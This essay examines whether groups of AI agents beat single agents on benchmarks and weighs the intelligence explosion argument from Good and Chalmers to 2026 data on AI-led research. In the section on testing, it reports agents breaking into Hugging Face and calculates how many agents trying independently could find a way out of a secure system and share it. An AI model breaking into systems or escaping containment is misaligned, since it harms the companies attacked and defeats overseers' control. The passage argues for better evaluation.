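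The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four kinds of group. In the first kind, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers together. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated each other without a coordinator, and the fourth added a coordinator to the debate. All arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a group.

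The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much the first two kinds of group differed from it. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
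| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Agents that debated without a coordinator did 9% better than a single agent on web research and 6% better on office tasks. Averaged over all the benchmarks and all four kinds of group, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read news about regulation while a second studies a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the material and made a wall in three turns. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one search and every agent could see the inventory. Groups with a coordinator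 averaged about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, so with a fixed budget each turn could contain only about a quarter as much reasoning.

Kim, Gu and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that groups of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. But single agents scored well below 45% on web research and command-line tasks, and adding a coordinator did not help there either. The rule's statistical term was also no longer significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for having only six benchmarks. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems a better guide to whether a group will help than how hard the task is.

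Combining different models in a team brought little benefit in a small test of 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

Some of the study's limits favour single agents. Its independent agents did not vote, so it did not test the advantage that independent sailors have. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which five agents together solved 89% of a set of short programming problems, where voting can correct mistakes. The groups also had at most nine members and a small budget, whereas a company may use many agents because it wants to spend more on a problem than one agent can use. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and two of its benchmarks had only 20 tasks per test, so small differences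 on them mean little.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that researchers derived such rules from tasks without a user. It concludes that anyone who proposes using a group of agents to serve users bears the burden of proof. That seems fair for ordinary work, since the groups often did worse than single agents on the same budget. Large, well-organised groups might still do things no single agent can.

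### What a test result describes

OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% on the financial tasks when working alone and 79% in groups with a coordinator. Anthropic's averaged 68% on the Minecraft tasks when working alone and 31% in groups that combined a coordinator with debate. The models were the same in each comparison, so these scores don't depend only on the model. Changing the harness can have as large an effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

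This matters most when a test is meant to find dangerous abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Tests of one agent can miss what a large number can do, even if they don't cooperate in clever ways. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out of a secure system. Twenty independent trials would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. But if 1,000 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99%, and it could then tell the others how in a single message.

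A test cannot cover every possible group, but whoever publishes a result can state which model they tested, which harness they used, how many copies ran together and how much computing power they used. The claim "This model is more intelligent" specifies only the model. If a company tests one agent and then sells coordinated groups of agents, its customers are using a different system from the one it tested.

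## The intelligence explosion argument, with and without the word

The best-known argument that AI could leave people far behind dates from 1965. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His reasoning has three steps:

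1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines can design better machines in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

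Good's definition guarantees that the machine can design better machines, because he required it to be better than humans at everything. But the explosion continues only if "better" means better at designing machines. If a machine designed a successor that was a brilliant physicist but a mediocre engineer, that successor could not continue the series. Yet Good's conclusion is about human intelligence as a whole, not just machine design.

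### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument more carefully. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
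2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others.

Chalmers argues that engineers should reach human-level AI much faster than evolution produced human intelligence, because they have foresight and evolution did not. The step to AI+ requires a method that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not such a method, he notes, but engineers can usually improve a learning program or train it for longer. The step to AI++ repeats Good's argument. Chalmers bases it on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always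 brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

"Intelligence" must therefore mean the same thing throughout the argument: the quality in which people compare machines with humans, the ability to design a successor, and whatever would make AI++ matter to us. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, would say the first premise has come true. But they judged the models by their performance in many fields and did not require the ability to design AI, which the average human also lacks. Someone who accepts their verdict and then assumes that such a system can build its own successor has changed the meaning of the word.

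Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ when he presented the argument in a talk, according to a critical commentary from the IEET, an American think tank. In the paper he defines all three by comparison with people, but he assumes a measure of intelligence without supplying one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the idea of an explosion, define intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which is roughly the ability to achieve many kinds of goals with limited resources. This definition avoids some disputes over the word, but it doesn't guarantee that a system with more of this ability will be better at AI research, which is one kind of goal among many.

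### Deleting the word

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, XiXiDu complains that people offer "intelligence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. XiXiDu suggests two tests. The first is to delete the word. Someone who predicts that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world could just say that it will invent nanotechnology and take over the world. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". The claim that an AI will use its superhuman magic to gain control of machinery through the internet tells us as much about how it will do so as the same claim with "intelligence".

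A commenter replied that "intelligent" can explain things in the same ordinary way as "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start or a lack of effort by the other animals as explanations. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, a larger army and better weapons. A biologist could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles, but people don't always need that much detail.

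This is a good reply when we can check the explanation. Anyone can time the cheetah on another day, and an army could test a general in war games with equal forces. Without a check, luck is hard to rule out. Another commenter imagines a general who wins four even battles in a row, which one in sixteen ordinary generals would do by chance. If one general in a hundred is a genius who always wins, and the rest win half their battles, a general with four straight wins has only a 14% chance of being a genius.

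Unlike speed, which helps a cheetah to win races but not to produce faster cheetahs, intelligence in Good's argument has to explain how a machine makes a better version of itself. The tests weaken this step of the argument most. If we delete the word, "a more intelligent machine will build a still more intelligent one" becomes "a machine will build another one". If we replace "intelligent" with "magical", the sentence is no less informative than before. To make it a prediction, someone has to say which ability increases and by how much.

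### The argument restated with measurable abilities

Chalmers shows how to do this in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces the word with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. H is an ability that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. He then needs three assumptions:

- People can create systems with more of G than they have themselves.
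- An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If these are true and nothing intervenes, G will grow enormously and H will grow with it. H could be skill at science, at making weapons or at making peace, and each needs its own evidence. Chalmers finds such growth more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

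Whether G explodes depends on r, the gain from one round of improvement divided by the gain from the round before. If r is 0.8 and the first round adds 10 points, the next two add 8 and 6.4, and the total never exceeds 50, five times the first gain. If r is 1.2, the total grows without limit. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first gain.

| Rounds | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
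| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |

The proportionality thesis implies that r is above 1. If each generation is 10% better than the last, starting from 100, the gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, and r is 1.1. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. An improvement of 10% might lead to one of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on. The systems would then level off about 21% above the starting point.

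The value of r depends on how much each gain speeds up research and how much harder the next gain is to find. Suppose one round makes a system 20% more productive as a researcher. If the next improvement takes as much work as the last, r is 1.2. If it takes 50% more work, r is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. Because r can change from round to round, a process could accelerate for ten rounds and then slow down.

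The value of r also depends on the unit. Suppose that successive systems write 100, 200, 400 and 800 working programs a day. The gains are 100, 200 and 400 programs, so r is 2. If we count doublings instead, every gain is 1, so r is 1. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. The unit should therefore be something people want more of, such as working programs or cures, rather than points on an index.

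Rounds can also become shorter. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that AIs do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the one after takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but physical limits would stop them before then. When r is 0.8, the total still cannot exceed five times the first gain, but shorter rounds make the gains arrive sooner. Even a system no cleverer than a person would do almost three years of thinking in a day if it ran 1,000 times as fast.

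### Whether many dimensions prevent an explosion

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns for years, which no person could do, and calculators have long been better at arithmetic. Nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so no mind will be the best at everything. The American magazine The New Atlantis praised the essay as an attack on the "false reification" of intelligence. In 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reached a similar conclusion about a single scale of intelligence.

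Scott Alexander replied to this kind of objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He regards concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, lifting and gripping. "Strong" is a useful word even though the question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Alexander notes that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and that the grip strength of a person's two hands correlates at 0.76.

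Alexander is right that a fuzzy concept can support true claims, and he claims only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that it will happen. His example is a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only strong people can open it and become stronger. But a fuzzy concept works best for large differences, like the difference in strength between Tyson and the grandmother. The process Chalmers describes begins with a system only slightly more intelligent than its creators, which is more like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger. If we compare programming ability instead of intelligence, we can measure even a small difference.

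Kelly's objection does little to weaken the restated argument, because the argument does not require one mind to be best at everything. A laboratory could use one system to write code, another to design chips and a third to plan experiments. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also finds his essay unconvincing. His doubt about the link between G and H still stands, however. Systems that became very good at AI research might remain poor at diplomacy or at running a hospital, and calling them more intelligent does not settle whether they would.

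The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a related complaint in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He says that "general intelligence" can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or accurate prediction. He parodies the argument with a story about engineers who build a robot to tell jokes. The robot becomes funnier, begins to help with its own redesign, and improves itself over a weekend until people die laughing. The parody depends on an unexplained move from skill at jokes to skill at engineering.

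The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response accepts that some futurists equivocate in this way but argues that avoiding the phrase "general intelligence" changes little in the debate. It points out that people are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. We did not evolve a separate ability for each, so whatever makes us good at them must be fairly general.

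The submarine example is convincing evidence that some abilities transfer widely, but it is less informative about how far the pattern extends. In the discussion of XiXiDu's post, one commenter pointed out that dogs, young children and people with very low IQs would make poor generals, chess players and mathematicians, and expected the advantages of intelligence to continue above the human level. Another replied that studies linking IQ to success mostly concern people near the middle of the range, so they are weak evidence about the top of the range, let alone beyond it.

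### The bitter lesson

Alexander's other defence comes from the history of AI. For decades, many researchers considered general intelligence an illusion and tried to build expert knowledge into their programs, with linguists helping on language and neuroscientists on vision. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that such programs have repeatedly lost to general methods that learn from data and use more computing power. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. OpenAI bet on one large learning system, and its models became better at many tasks together.

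This is strong evidence that "get better at learning in general" can be a useful aim, which is what Wang meant by fruitfulness. It doesn't show that computing power alone is enough. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, larger models gained little until laboratories also trained them to reason.

The bitter lesson is also a problem for anyone who expects a very fast explosion. If better AI comes mostly from more computing power, a clever system cannot improve itself just by thinking. Alexander expects AI to design better chips, which would then support larger models. That is a feedback loop, but manufacturing the chips, building the data centres and supplying the electricity can each take years.

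### Desert islands and server farms

Cegłowski accuses people who fear superintelligence of treating intelligence as a property of individual minds, when a whole civilisation shares it. His example is the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor makes a radio out of coconuts, but he and his fellow castaways cannot build a boat. Cegłowski thinks Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make microchips again.

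Chollet made a similar case in a 2017 essay, two years before he proposed his own measure of intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, in which he writes that a person's brain is one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and that the environment is now what limits our intelligence. A better brain would therefore achieve little without better surroundings. In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a podcast extract, Chollet adds that the idea of an explosion relies on a definition of intelligence that its supporters never state. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to grow linearly, as science does.

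MIRI thinks the island example supports the opposite conclusion. Computers can share what they learn much faster than people can. MIRI pictures a server farm with an "Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer in a rack). Each Einstein starts with humanity's accumulated knowledge, can share insights instantly, and can copy itself when more hardware arrives.

The reply succeeds against the comparison with castaways, because an AI in a data centre has access to a civilisation's knowledge and can pay people to do things for it. But copies of one model share many of its weaknesses, and groups of agents often do worse than a single agent on the same budget. The Einsteins would also need computing power, and a laboratory cannot use the same chips to run them and train their successor at the same time.

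The disagreement in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is partly about how much a better brain can do. Chollet had written that believers in an intelligence explosion regard intelligence as almost a supernatural power over the environment. MIRI answers that a chimpanzee might describe humans that way. The example shows that differences between brains matter, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to build submarines. But surroundings matter too, because a human raised among chimpanzees wouldn't learn to build them either. The restated argument can allow for both influences, as long as the surroundings also improve from one round to the next.

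Cegłowski has two further objections to self-improvement. First, he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it repeatedly to become the greatest surgeon who ever lived, and a neural network may be as interconnected as a brain. Second, he thinks engineers can improve a neural network only by retraining it on more data. MIRI replies that an AI could install a faster way of doing its calculations, or write the program for a new system. A system can also continue the loop without editing its own network, by training a successor from scratch, though this takes time and computing power.

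The other objection is that children take years to become intelligent, and that an AI would also have to learn from the world at human speed. MIRI answers with a calculation about doctors. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years sees about 100,000, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service sees in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would therefore have about fifty thousand years of medical experience. This is a good answer where people have already recorded the experience, but it does not help when nobody has done the experiment yet. Doctors who want to know whether a new drug prevents strokes over five years have to wait five years, however many patients they study.

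Kelly calls neglecting this problem "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. His objection still applies to the restated argument, because H may depend on experiments that G does not speed up. It applies less to AI research, where many experiments consist of running programs, although large training runs still take time.

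Cegłowski also doubts that an intelligent machine would try to improve itself, and gives the example of a brilliant roommate who spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. The restated argument works even if the machine has no ambitions, because companies already want better models and can instruct the current ones to work on them. Since the motivation comes from people, they might also decide to stop. Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is most likely to halt an explosion.

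### Whether improvements become harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, divides the singularity hypothesis into a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that its growth will cause a break in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and the paper's objection from diminishing returns targets the claim of accelerating growth. If researchers make the easy improvements first, each later one will take more work, and better researchers may not make up for the added difficulty.

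Kelly reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029, conceded to him in writing that AI gains levels of ability at a steady rate, because each level requires exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion, since effort grows exponentially while ability rises one level at a time. In the terms used above, r would be about 1 if ability is measured in levels, and it would stay there only while the effort kept growing.

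Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection to the loop itself, but he expects a 10% increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs that increase the next generation's ability by more than 10%. He points out that Alan Turing was not enormously more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This example shows that a small difference in ability can have a large effect once. An explosion requires the effect to repeat, with each system designing a better one, which Turing's computer did not do.

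In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding observes that people have long used superhuman tools to build better tools. Computer programs make calculations and drawings that no human could, and engineers use them to design new machines of almost every kind. Vinding cites the writer Ramez Naam, who treats the chipmaker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence because it employs large teams who use its computers to design new ones. The result has been continued growth rather than a sudden explosion.

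Intel's record is evidence against the idea that any self-improving loop must explode, but it is weaker evidence about a loop that runs without people. Intel's computers became faster every few years while its engineers did not, so the engineers' share of the work limited the pace. AI that could do their share would remove that limit.

### Evidence from 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so an independent check would be useful. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

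These findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, and the pace would rise by only 35%. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. At 90%, the work would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. These are upper limits, but they show that most of the acceleration could come late, when few human tasks are left. That the pace hasn't doubled so far is therefore weak evidence that it never will.

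The rise in Claude's share is not evidence of an explosion either. The share doesn't measure gains in ability, and some of the work may be extra tasks that nobody would have done without a cheap assistant. The share also doesn't show whether the next improvement is harder to find.

Epoch's index of model capability is closer to a measure of output. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If output is measured in index points, that would make r about 1. But companies also spent much more on computing in those years, and researchers learned from each other, so AI systems were responsible for only part of the rise. If progress kept steady while spending grew, improvements may already be getting harder to find. However, 14 points today may be worth more than 14 points two years ago.

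A laboratory could estimate r more directly by giving two teams of equally good researchers the same computing power and six months to improve a model. One team would use this year's AI assistants, and the other would use last year's. The difference between their results would show how much the newer assistants add. Repeating the comparison each year, starting from the new model, would show whether that help is growing faster than the difficulty of the work.
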